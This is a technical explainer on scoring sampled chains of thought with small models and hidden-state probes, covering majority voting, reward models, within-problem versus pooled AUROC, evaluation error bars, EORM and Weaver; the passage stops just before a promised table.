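# Cheap verifiers for sampled reasoning: scoring chains of thought with small models and hidden states

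## What is a cheap verifier, and why is one wanted?

A language model given the same mathematics problem several times will often produce several different answers. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Two runs on the same problem can therefore diverge early and reach different answers. Each run produces a chain, which is written reasoning with a final answer at the end. On hard problems, often only some of the chains reach the right answer, so something has to choose between them.

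A verifier, or scorer, is a program that assigns a number to each chain of thought so that a user can keep the chain with the highest number. It is usually a second language model about as large as the generator, the model that wrote the chains. A cheap verifier takes little compute compared with generation. It may be a much smaller language model that reads the text, or a small classifier that reads numbers the generator already computed while writing the chain.

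### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose a shop raises the price of a coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%, and the coat now costs 48 euros. What did it cost at first? The right answer is 50, since 50 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 48. The tempting wrong answer is 48, on the thought that the two changes cancel. Say that a generator writes eight chains, the candidates, and that some scorer gives them these (invented) scores:

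| Candidate | Reasoning | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two changes cancel | 48 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Undoes the cut, then the rise | 50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | The two changes cancel | 48 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Applies both changes to 48 | 46.08 | 0.22 |
| 5 | The two changes cancel | 48 | 0.74 |
| 6 | Divides 48 by 0.96 | 50 | 0.57 |
| 7 | Undoes only the cut | 60 | 0.30 |
| 8 | The two changes cancel | 48 | 0.35 |

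Majority voting returns the final answer that most candidates agree on. Here 48 gets four votes and the correct answer, 50, gets two, so majority voting returns the wrong answer. Best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates, returns the candidate with the highest score, which here is candidate 2, and it is right. The scorer is not especially good, since it ranks candidate 5, which is wrong, above candidate 6, which is right. This error doesn't change the result because best-of-N uses only the top-ranked candidate.

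Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is right. It is the ceiling for any selection rule, since no rule can pick a right answer that none of the chains contains. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it for k candidates from a larger pool of N, of which C are correct, by averaging this quantity over problems:

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

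The fraction is the chance that k candidates drawn from the pool are all wrong. In the coat example, where two of the eight chains are correct, the formula gives 25% for one draw, 79% for four and 100% for all eight.

Majority voting is the baseline that any scorer has to beat, because it needs no training and no model calls beyond those that generate the chains. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct chains, even when they reason differently, agree on their final answer more often than wrong ones do. With 40 chains per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The hypothesis fails in cases like the coat problem, where one mistake is so natural that many chains make it. Voting also needs final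 answers that software can compare, so it cannot choose between eight essays.

### How much a better choice could gain

Some tasks need no scorer, because unit tests can check a program and a proof checker can check a formal proof. For these tasks, one correct candidate can be enough to solve the problem. Brown and colleagues raised the share of software issues that one model fixed from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. Mathematics problems stated in plain language have no such test. On a sample from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 candidates and for 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from voting or reward models rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

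That gap probably overstates how much a scorer could help, because some of the right answers in 10,000 attempts will be luck. In the same experiments, the tiny model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems on one try and 57% within 10,000 tries.

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic picture, using a newer generator, Qwen3-8B, with 32 candidates per problem on six sets of competition mathematics. On average, a random pick was right 46.4% of the time and the majority vote 54.2%. Pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, is about 70% when calculated from the paper's problem counts, slightly below the reported average of 71.83%. Majority voting therefore scored about 16 points lower than a perfect selector would have.

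### What a scorer learns from

A scorer learns from labelled chains, and the cheapest label is the final answer. One takes problems with known answers, samples chains from a generator, and marks each chain 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it does not. An outcome reward model trained on these marks gives a finished chain one number r between 0 and 1. Training pushes r towards the mark y by minimising

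$$-\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

which is near zero when r is close to y and very large when r is confidently wrong. Nobody has to read the chains. The weakness is that a chain can make two mistakes that cancel, land on the right answer and earn a 1 anyway.

A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of the chain and is trained with the same loss, summed over the steps. To get one score for the whole chain, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest.

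Step labels are harder to get than answer labels. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and released 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions as PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* instead had a model write eight continuations from the end of each step, and marked the step as good if any of them reached the right answer. A softer variant uses the fraction that did. Such a label measures whether the generator can still reach the right answer from that step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct, because a model may recover from an error or go wrong after a correct step.

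A third source of step labels is a large language model that judges each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), working on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained PRMs on all three kinds of label. The ranking depended on the test. For choosing among eight candidates, labels from continuations did best, at 65.9% against 64.9% for human labels. For finding the first wrong step, human labels did best by a wide margin, with an average F1 (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions) of 56.5 against 40.1 for labels from continuations. The human lead on the second test is more striking because the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the continuation set. The one-point difference on the first test may mean little.

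### From the first trained verifiers to 7 billion parameters

The method of sampling solutions, labelling them by final answer and ranking them with a verifier goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that also introduced GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to generate solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, and trained a second model, by default of the same size, to predict which were correct. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

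Interest then moved to judging individual reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reported similar final-answer error rates on GSM8K for the two kinds of supervision, 12.9% with process labels and 13.8% with outcome labels. However, ranking with a process reward model lowered the error rate in the reasoning to 3.4%, compared with 12.7% for the equivalent method with outcome labels.

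On the harder MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues found a difference in final answers too. Their PRM, fine-tuned from GPT-4, chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model at every number of candidates, and its lead grew with that number. The two reward models were trained on different data, which makes the comparison less clear, but smaller models trained on identical solutions ranked in the same order.

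These verifiers were large. *Math-Shepherd* built its verifiers on models with 34 and 70 billion parameters. Later open PRMs were mostly smaller. Of those that Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared in January 2025, one had 1.5 billion parameters, one had 72 billion, and the rest had 7 or 8 billion. The generator in that comparison also had 7 billion parameters, so checking a chain took nearly as much arithmetic as writing it, although checking takes less time because a verifier can read a finished chain in one pass.

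The extra computation improved accuracy little, if at all. Averaged over seven benchmarks with eight candidates each, majority voting scored 66.2% and pass@8 was 74.7%. The team's own 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6%, while the eight other PRMs of about that size all scored below majority voting. Even the 72-billion-parameter PRM, ten times the size of the generator, reached only 69.3%. These results come from one generator and a small N, but they suggest that a verifier of the generator's own size is not clearly worth the added compute.

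### Two ways to save

One way to reduce the computation is to still score the text, but with a smaller model. EORM, a text verifier that *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses for comparison, has 55 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the usual 7 billion. Because its only input is the text, a verifier of this kind can score chains from any generator, including one available to outsiders only through a paid API.

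The other way is to avoid processing the text a second time. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden state for that token. The models of about 7 billion parameters used in several of the early studies have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The model turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The computation at each token also draws on the tokens before it, so the hidden state at the end of a chain can hold information about the problem and everything the model has written since.

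A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the language model stays frozen. The simplest kind multiplies each of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This takes almost no computation compared with the billions of operations needed to generate each token. Other designs use a larger network. Li and Zhu use one with about 2 million parameters, which takes in the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. Yu and colleagues feed the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter generator into a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. All of these need access to the generator's internals, which outside users of a closed commercial model do not have. A probe also cannot simply be reused with a different generator, because the new generator's hidden states have their own layout.

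### Why anyone expects this to work

The case for a small reader depends on the hypothesis that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is clearly true of the coat problem, where the solver has to see that the two percentages apply to different amounts, while the checker can multiply 50 by 1.2 and then by 0.8 and look for 48. Cobbe and colleagues took the general claim as a premise, and their experiments gave it some support. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and a verifier far smaller than its generator still helped a great deal. But they suspected that small verifiers did well because they often used "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking thoroughly, and heuristics that work on grade-school problems may not work on other problems.

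Size may matter more for checking than the hypothesis implies. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters for the probability that an answer they had just given was true. The larger models were better at this, and the researchers suggest that verification improves faster than generation as models grow. If so, small verifiers are at a disadvantage. But the Qwen team's comparison includes two PRMs from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that averaged 64.2% and 64.8%. The smaller one was almost as accurate with about a fifth of the parameters, though neither beat the majority vote.

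Reading hidden states relies on a different hypothesis, that a generator's internal computation reflects whether what it has written is correct, even when the text gives no sign of it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested this on short true and false statements about six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They recorded two models' hidden states as they read the statements, then trained a small network to tell true from false using those states. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the facts of one subject. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model, against 50% for guessing. When they gave one of the models a few examples and asked it whether statements were true, it did barely better than chance.

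*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested probes not on single sentences but on the long chains of thought that reasoning models write, which often include several attempted answers. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe told right intermediate answers from wrong ones with an AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on logic puzzles.

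Such a figure can also mislead. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, and warned that a model might be learning how hard the question is in general. A probe on finished chains could learn the same thing. It would look accurate on a mixture of easy and hard problems, because chains for the easy ones are mostly right. But it would not help choose among the eight candidates for the coat problem, which all answer the same question and would get about the same score.

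## How do you test whether a scorer can choose between answers?

A scorer is good at choosing if it scores the correct candidates for a problem higher than the incorrect ones. For probes, researchers usually report the AUROC. This is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain in which the correct chain scores higher, with a tie counting as half, so chance is 0.5. But when the chains come from many problems, nearly all the pairs compare chains for different problems, so the AUROC mostly measures comparisons that choosing an answer never requires.

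### Two kinds of pairs

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of pairs with an identity:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both chains answer the same problem. The within-problem AUROC covers those pairs, and the between-problem AUROC covers all the others.

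Take an easy problem on which 9 of 10 chains are correct and a hard one on which 1 of 10 is. Suppose that a score only recognises the easy problem, so that all ten of its chains get 1 and all ten chains for the hard problem get 0. The 10 correct and 10 incorrect chains make 100 pairs:

| Correct chain from | Incorrect chain from | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
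| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | 0 |

So λ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5, and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82:

$$0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.82 \times \tfrac{81}{82} = 0.90$$

Although the pooled AUROC is high, at 0.90, the scorer gives all ten candidates for each problem the same score, so best-of-N has to pick one at random. The pick is right 90% of the time on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one, for an average of 50%, the same as with no scorer.

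Pooled AUROC can also be low for a scorer that chooses well. A scorer could rank the candidates perfectly within each problem but give every chain for the hard problem a higher score than any chain for the easy one. It would choose correctly both times, but its pooled AUROC would be 0.19. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) similarly notes that pooling the parts of a benchmark can reverse the order of two methods when the parts differ in difficulty.

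Adding problems makes this worse. With 50 such easy problems and 50 hard ones, λ falls to 0.0036, while the score that only separates easy problems from hard ones still gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Ranking the candidates perfectly within all 100 problems would add at most 0.002 through the same-problem pairs, too little to notice. If a study samples only one chain per problem, as many do, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC cannot show whether the scorer can choose between answers to the same problem.

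The within-problem AUROC is a much better guide, but it doesn't measure how often the scorer chooses a right answer. In the coat example, the scorer ranked 11 of the 12 correct-incorrect pairs correctly (0.92) and chose a right answer. If candidate 5, which was wrong, had scored 0.90 instead of 0.74, the AUROC would have dropped only to 10 of 12 (0.83), but best-of-N would have returned the wrong answer. A test of a scorer should therefore report both the within-problem AUROC and the accuracy of best-of-N.

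### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how high the pooled AUROC can get when a score uses no information about the chain. The test used a public collection of 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each chain's score was the pass rate of the other chains for the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other chain, so the score was 1 if that chain was right and 0 if it was wrong. This proxy for difficulty also ignores the wording of the question, and its pooled AUROC was 0.873. On 64 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same method gave 0.917.

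Papers on hidden-state probes have reported pooled scores between 0.79 and 0.95, but Bulut found that none of them compared the probe with a baseline given only the question. Their pooled scores therefore cannot rule out that the probes detect only how difficult the question is. Bulut rebuilt one of these probes, which uses the first four tokens of a chain, and its score fell from 0.849 pooled to 0.496 within problems.

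The same thing happens with agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, collected benchmarks on which the same agent tried each task several times. They open with two real tasks that match the worked example, one that the agent solved nine times in ten and another that it solved once in ten. Their largest collection holds 80,036 runs on 3,591 software tasks by an agent running on three Llama-3 models. A "difficulty oracle", which predicted each run's outcome from how often the same model failed at the same task in its other runs, had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

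The oracle gave every run of a task that task's average failure rate, so its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500. Leaving each run's own result out of the average would be a mistake, because successful runs would then look slightly worse than failed ones and the within-task AUROC would be 0. In two single-model collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs of different tasks.

### What remains within a problem

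These baselines have no access to the chain, so they could not choose between answers to the same problem better than chance. Real scorers, which have that access, do somewhat better.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied training-free scores computed from the generator's own next-token probabilities. One is the logit gap, which is the highest logit minus the twentieth-highest, averaged over the chain. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. A large gap means that the model usually gave one token a much higher logit than most others. The researchers sampled 512 chains per question from each of five open models, for a total of 660,480 chains. The questions were 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond.

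The correct chain had the larger gap in 80.1% of pairs where the two chains answered different questions, and in 58.3% of pairs where they answered the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the 80.1% figure, because 99.05% of the pairs combined chains from different questions. Different-question pairs were also easier in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure.

Part of this difference comes from questions that a model always or never solves, which are easy to tell apart but don't offer a choice between right and wrong chains. Zhou and colleagues checked this by keeping only the questions with both kinds of chain. The logit gap's score for ranking questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its score for ranking chains within a question was 0.615, and the difference between the two was no longer statistically clear. (The 0.615 counts every question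 equally, while the 58.3% counts every pair equally, which gives more weight to questions with many pairs. A paper should say which it uses.) On this evidence, certainty is a mediocre guide to both a question's difficulty and a chain's correctness, and the pooled figure makes it look like a good guide to correctness.

A probe trained on finished reasoning shows the same pattern. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the final answer, using 10,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. They tested it on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten chains per question. The table gives the results for chains generated by Qwen3-14B. Answer frequency, which majority voting relies on, is the share of chains that give the same answer.

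| Test questions | Probe, pooled AUROC | Probe, within-question AUROC | Answer frequency, within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

Over all four sets, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650, against 0.637 for answer frequency. For a second generator, Ministral-3-8B, the probe did worse than answer frequency, at 0.637 against 0.669. These sets contain factual questions, and mathematics may be different, since a chain that works out an answer has more places where it can visibly go wrong.

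Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a weak signal in agent runs that grows as a run goes on. In the Llama-3 collection, a predictor using the first five turns of a run scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within a task. With the first twenty turns, it scored 0.746 pooled and 0.653 within a task. In another collection, from a stronger model, the within-task score stayed at chance throughout the first twenty turns.

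### From weak ranking to poor choices

Weak ranking within a problem leads to poor choices. Zhou and colleagues compared several selection rules on the same 256 candidates per question. Choosing the chain with the highest self-certainty, a measure closely related to the logit gap, gave 73.85% accuracy, while majority voting gave 78.71%. With that many candidates, one wrong chain with an unusually high score is enough to produce a wrong answer. Xi and colleagues' trained probe did better, but choosing its highest-scoring chain only roughly matched majority voting and was far less accurate than pass@N.

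*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a small model that reasons in hidden states instead of text. The scorers told problems apart with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86, but among alternative continuations for one problem, their scores correlated at only about 0.1 with the true chance of success. The model solved 42.3% of problems without search, and at least one of 16 continuations was right for 53.3%, but the best of 90 search configurations was 0.9 points less accurate than using no search.

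They also prove that if every score is within ε of the candidate's true chance of being right, the chosen candidate's true chance is at most 2ε below the best one's. This follows because the chosen candidate scores at least as high as the best one. A scorer with an error of 0.1 can still tell an easy problem, at 0.9, from a hard one, at 0.1, but it can pick the worst candidate for a problem if the candidates differ by only 0.15.

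A difficulty signal can still show where to spend compute. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs on 500 software tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens. A policy that favoured tasks with a good estimated chance of success for the tokens they would use solved 162 tasks on average, while trying the tasks in turn solved 53. On another model's runs, stopping those that a monitor predicted would fail brought no gain. In their simulations of better monitors, stopping early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

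### Baselines for a fair test

A scorer's accuracy means little without other selection rules to compare it with, all applied to the same candidates. These are the comparisons to ask for:

| Comparison | How to compute it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Average accuracy of all candidates | The floor, and the result for a scorer that reads only difficulty |
| Majority voting | Most common final answer | Does the scorer improve on counting? |
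| Pass@N | Share of problems with at least one right candidate | The ceiling |
| Chain length | Use length alone as the score | Has the scorer merely learned length? |
| Token confidence | Use the generator's average certainty as the score | Does training add anything to a free signal? |
| Question only | Train a predictor that never receives the chain | How much of the pooled AUROC is difficulty? |

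Random choice and pass@N are the reference points for judging the other results. In the *TrajSelector* comparison from the previous section, majority voting closed a third of the gap between them, so a scorer that also closed a third would have been no more accurate than voting.

Length is worth including as a baseline because it can score well in pooled results. On runs from one of the open models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, a baseline with three measures of length beat their best hidden-state probe by 0.03 to 0.09 in pooled AUROC, depending on how much of the run it covered. Within a task, the length baseline's AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, about chance, so it didn't help tell a good run from a bad one. A researcher with only the pooled figures would have concluded that length predicts failure better than hidden states do.

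The question-only baseline can be simple. Bulut used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, a few counts such as the number of characters and equations, and the name of the generator. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.83 on a small held-out set of 33 runs. Bulut notes that a probe on the generator's hidden states before it starts to write would be a stronger baseline. Researchers with several chains per problem can test the scorer within problems directly, but when there is only one chain per problem, the only evidence is a gain over the question-only baseline.

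A hidden-state scorer should also be compared with a simple scorer that uses only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the two on 237 pairs of chains, each with one right and one wrong chain for the same question, using 48 tokens from each chain. A text scorer based only on which words occur picked the right chain in 76% of pairs, and the hidden-state scorer did so in 71%. With so few pairs, this difference doesn't prove that the text scorer is better, but it gives no reason to seek access to hidden states.

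Finally, all the chains for a problem must go into either the training data or the test data. If they are split between the two, the scorer can learn during training that a particular problem is easy, which can inflate its test score.

### How wide the error bars are

Many papers on selection report results on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. One problem is therefore worth 3.3 points, about the size of many reported improvements. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to treat such evaluations as experiments and to report standard errors. For accuracy p on Q problems, with one answer to each, the standard error is

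$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Q}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of 50% accuracy on 164 problems, where the standard error is about 4 points. At the same accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points either way. On 500 problems, the interval extends about 4 points either way.

Measured intervals are about as wide as the formula predicts. In *STEPS* (2026), a model scored 77.1% on AIME 2024, with a 95% interval from 62.7% to 89.4%. On 500 MATH problems, its interval was narrower, from 96.0% to 98.5%, partly because its score was close to 100%. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), one 70-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70% across repeated runs.

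Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is hard to believe, since the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. It may be the difference between the best and worst runs. Their advice to average at least ten runs is sound either way.

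Repetition removes only some of the noise, however, because a score depends both on which chains the generator sampled and on which problems the contest contained. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) gives the variance from sampling chains as about p(1−p)/(Qk), where p is accuracy, Q is the number of problems and k is the number of chains per problem. At 50% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is 2.3 points with 16 chains per problem and 1.1 with 64. These figures are upper limits, because a model solves some problems every time and others never. Sampling more chains does not reduce the noise from the choice of problems, even at 512 chains for each of 30 problems, so an error bar should come from resampling whole problems.

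In best-of-N, a single run draws N candidates per problem and chooses once. Zhou and colleagues stored 1,024 chains per question and repeated the choice 128 times on random sets of 256, which averages out much of the random variation from sampling. The ceiling, pass@N, should also be averaged over repeated draws. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), pass@8 on AIME 2024 averaged 56.5% over 16 evaluations of the same model, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

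Comparing two scorers on the same candidates gives a much more precise estimate of the difference between them, because the problems on which they agree cancel out. Suppose one scorer chooses correctly on 18 of 30 problems and another on 16, and they disagree on only four, which split three to one. The difference is 6.7 points. Its standard error is about 13 points if the results are treated as separate experiments, but 6.6 if they are paired by problem. That still isn't enough to show that the first scorer is better, since four tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as three to one 62.5% of the time. If the scorers kept disagreeing at this rate, the 95% interval around a 3-point gain would exclude zero only after nearly 600 problems, or about 20 years of AIME.

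## Can a small model that reads the text do the job?

The most direct way to reduce the compute a verifier needs is to use a smaller model for the same task. Researchers have tried this with models of 55 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These scorers can choose well when the problems and chains resemble their training data. They do worse on chains from an unfamiliar generator, and on competition mathematics even a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer did worse than majority voting.

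A small model that reads the chain of thought needs only the text, which is a great advantage over hidden-state scorers. The same model can therefore score the output of a commercial model behind an API, chains saved months ago, or a pool of candidates from several generators.

### EORM: from a chain to one number

EORM, the 55-million-parameter scorer that Li and Zhu used for comparison, comes from Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*. The name stands for Energy Outcome Reward Model. It scores a chain in three steps:

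1. Software joins the question and the chain into one text, splits it into at most 4,096 tokens and puts a special marker token in front.
2. A Transformer encoder with two layers processes the tokens. In a generator, each token can draw only on earlier ones, but in an encoder every token can draw on all the others.
3. A small network turns the encoder's final vector for the marker token into a single number, the energy. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the lowest energy.

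The term "energy" comes from physics, where low-energy states are more likely. An energy-based model gives a chain y a probability proportional to exp(−E(y)). Computing that probability would require summing over every possible chain, which is infeasible, but choosing among eight candidates only requires comparing their energies. In practice, the energy is therefore an ordinary score with its sign reversed.

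The paper lists a vector width of 4,096, which would make the model about ten times too large for its 55 million parameters. A width of 768 would fit. The table that maps tokens to vectors would then take up about 39 million parameters, and the two layers that process the text would have only about 14 million.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

An ordinary outcome reward model learns from one chain at a time. EORM learns from pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect chain for the same problem. If Y₊ is the set of correct chains for a problem and Y₋ the set of incorrect ones, the loss is

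$$\frac{1}{|Y_+||Y_-|}\sum_{y_+\in Y_+}\sum_{y_-\in Y_-}\log\left(1+e^{E(y_+)-E(y_-)}\right)$$

The formula follows from a model of contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each contestant has a positive strength, and the chance that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two. EORM sets a chain's strength to exp(−E). The chance that the correct chain wins is then

$$\frac{e^{-E(y_+)}}{e^{-E(y_+)}+e^{-E(y_-)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{E(y_+)-E(y_-)}}$$

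and the loss is the negative logarithm of that chance, averaged over all pairs.

The coat problem, with two correct chains and six incorrect ones, gives 12 pairs. A pair with equal energies contributes 0.69 to the average. If the correct chain's energy is lower by 2, the pair contributes 0.13, and if it is higher by 2, 2.13. Training also adjusts the energies about seven times as strongly for the misordered pair as for the well-ordered one, so it concentrates on the mistakes.

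EORM cannot reduce this loss by learning how difficult each problem is. If it lowered the energy of every chain for an easy problem by 5, the differences between those chains, and therefore the loss, would not change. The same change would lower the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary outcome reward model, because most chains for an easy problem are correct. Jiang and colleagues skip problems whose chains are all right or all wrong, since these provide no pairs.

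The drawback is that a chain's energy alone doesn't show whether the chain is correct. If all eight candidates are wrong, one of them still has the lowest energy, and nothing in the training makes that energy differ from a correct chain's.

### What EORM achieved

Jiang and colleagues trained EORM on about 15 million chains. Five open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each wrote 256 chains per training problem from GSM8K and MATH. Each chain was labeled only by whether its final answer was right. Training took about 36 hours on four H100 GPUs.

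In the tests, EORM chose from 256 new candidates per problem. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, it reached 90.7% on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH, while the generator alone scored 76.6% and 28.9%. These gains are large, but the comparison favors EORM because it picks from 256 attempts while the models it is compared with answer once. The tables don't include majority voting on the same chains, so we can't tell how much of the gain a simple vote would have produced.

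The gain was smallest for the strongest generator. On MATH, EORM added 35.9 points to Mistral 7B, which solved 12.9% of problems on its own, but only 2.4 points to Qwen 2.5 7B, which solved 63.4% and so still had more than a third of the problems left to gain. One plausible explanation is that a weak generator's wrong chains often ramble or break off, while a strong generator's wrong chains read much like its right ones. A scorer that relies on such coarse cues would then be least useful for strong generators, which people generally prefer to use.

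Li and Zhu report similar results. They trained EORM for newer Qwen3 generators and had it choose among eight candidates. It generally did worse than a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the three harder of their four benchmarks, and a hidden-state scorer with 2 million parameters matched or beat it in 15 of 16 settings. When they compared inputs for a small scorer, a text-only verifier had a within-problem AUROC of 0.519, barely above chance.

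### Weaver: weighing verifiers without an answer key

EORM learned only from right and wrong answers. A small model can also learn from the scores of larger verifiers, which is called distillation. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built Weaver, which combines up to 33 verifiers into one strong teacher. Some are reward models, and others are general language models prompted to judge whether an answer is right. Most have between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

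Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 candidate responses per question for four benchmarks: MATH500, GPQA Diamond, MMLU College and MMLU Pro. The last two are sets of exam questions. Majority voting averaged 72.2% across the four. The top reward model on a public leaderboard did only slightly better, at 72.7%, and an equal-weight average of the top ten did worse, at 69.1%. On MATH500, the best single reward model chose correctly for 94.4% of problems, but identifying that model required knowing the correct answers.

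Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose that verifiers A, B and C each vote "right" or "wrong" on thousands of chains, that each is equally accurate on right and wrong chains, and that their errors are independent. If A's accuracy is a and B's is b, they agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so

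$$2\times\text{agreement}-1=(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

Say that A and B agree on 74% of chains, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, which gives

$$(2a-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.16}{0.12}=0.64$$

So A's accuracy is 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, without using any known answers. The equations also have a mirror solution in which all three are worse than chance, so we have to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

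Bayes' rule turns these accuracies into weights. A vote from a verifier with accuracy a has weight log(a/(1−a)), which is 2.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Assuming that half of all chains are correct, a chain that A approves and the other two reject is accepted by 2.2 to 1.8, whereas a simple majority would reject it.

The full method lets a verifier's accuracy differ between right and wrong chains. It fits all the agreement rates together and uses the share of chains that are correct. Labels for about 1% of the questions, typically 5 to 10, provide that share and set the cut-off that turns each continuous score into a vote. Weaver also drops some verifiers that approve almost everything or almost nothing.

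Weaver averaged 87.7%, about 4 points below pass@100. In a separate comparison, a few labels raised the score from 79.0% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to 84.5% with labels for 1% of questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Labeling more questions brought no further gain. The method actually needs somewhat more labels than this, since the researchers had already used the benchmarks' training questions to exclude reward models that ranked no better than chance. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because two verifiers that make the same mistakes will agree on them, and the method will count that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

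### How much survives distillation

Running dozens of large verifiers on every chain takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained ModernBERT-Large, a pretrained encoder with 396 million parameters, to predict Weaver's probability that a chain is correct. They used it as a cross-encoder, which processes the question and answer together as one text. It uses about 0.03% as much computation as the large verifiers.

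The table shows its accuracy by the share of each benchmark used for training. The last column averages the results for the four benchmarks.

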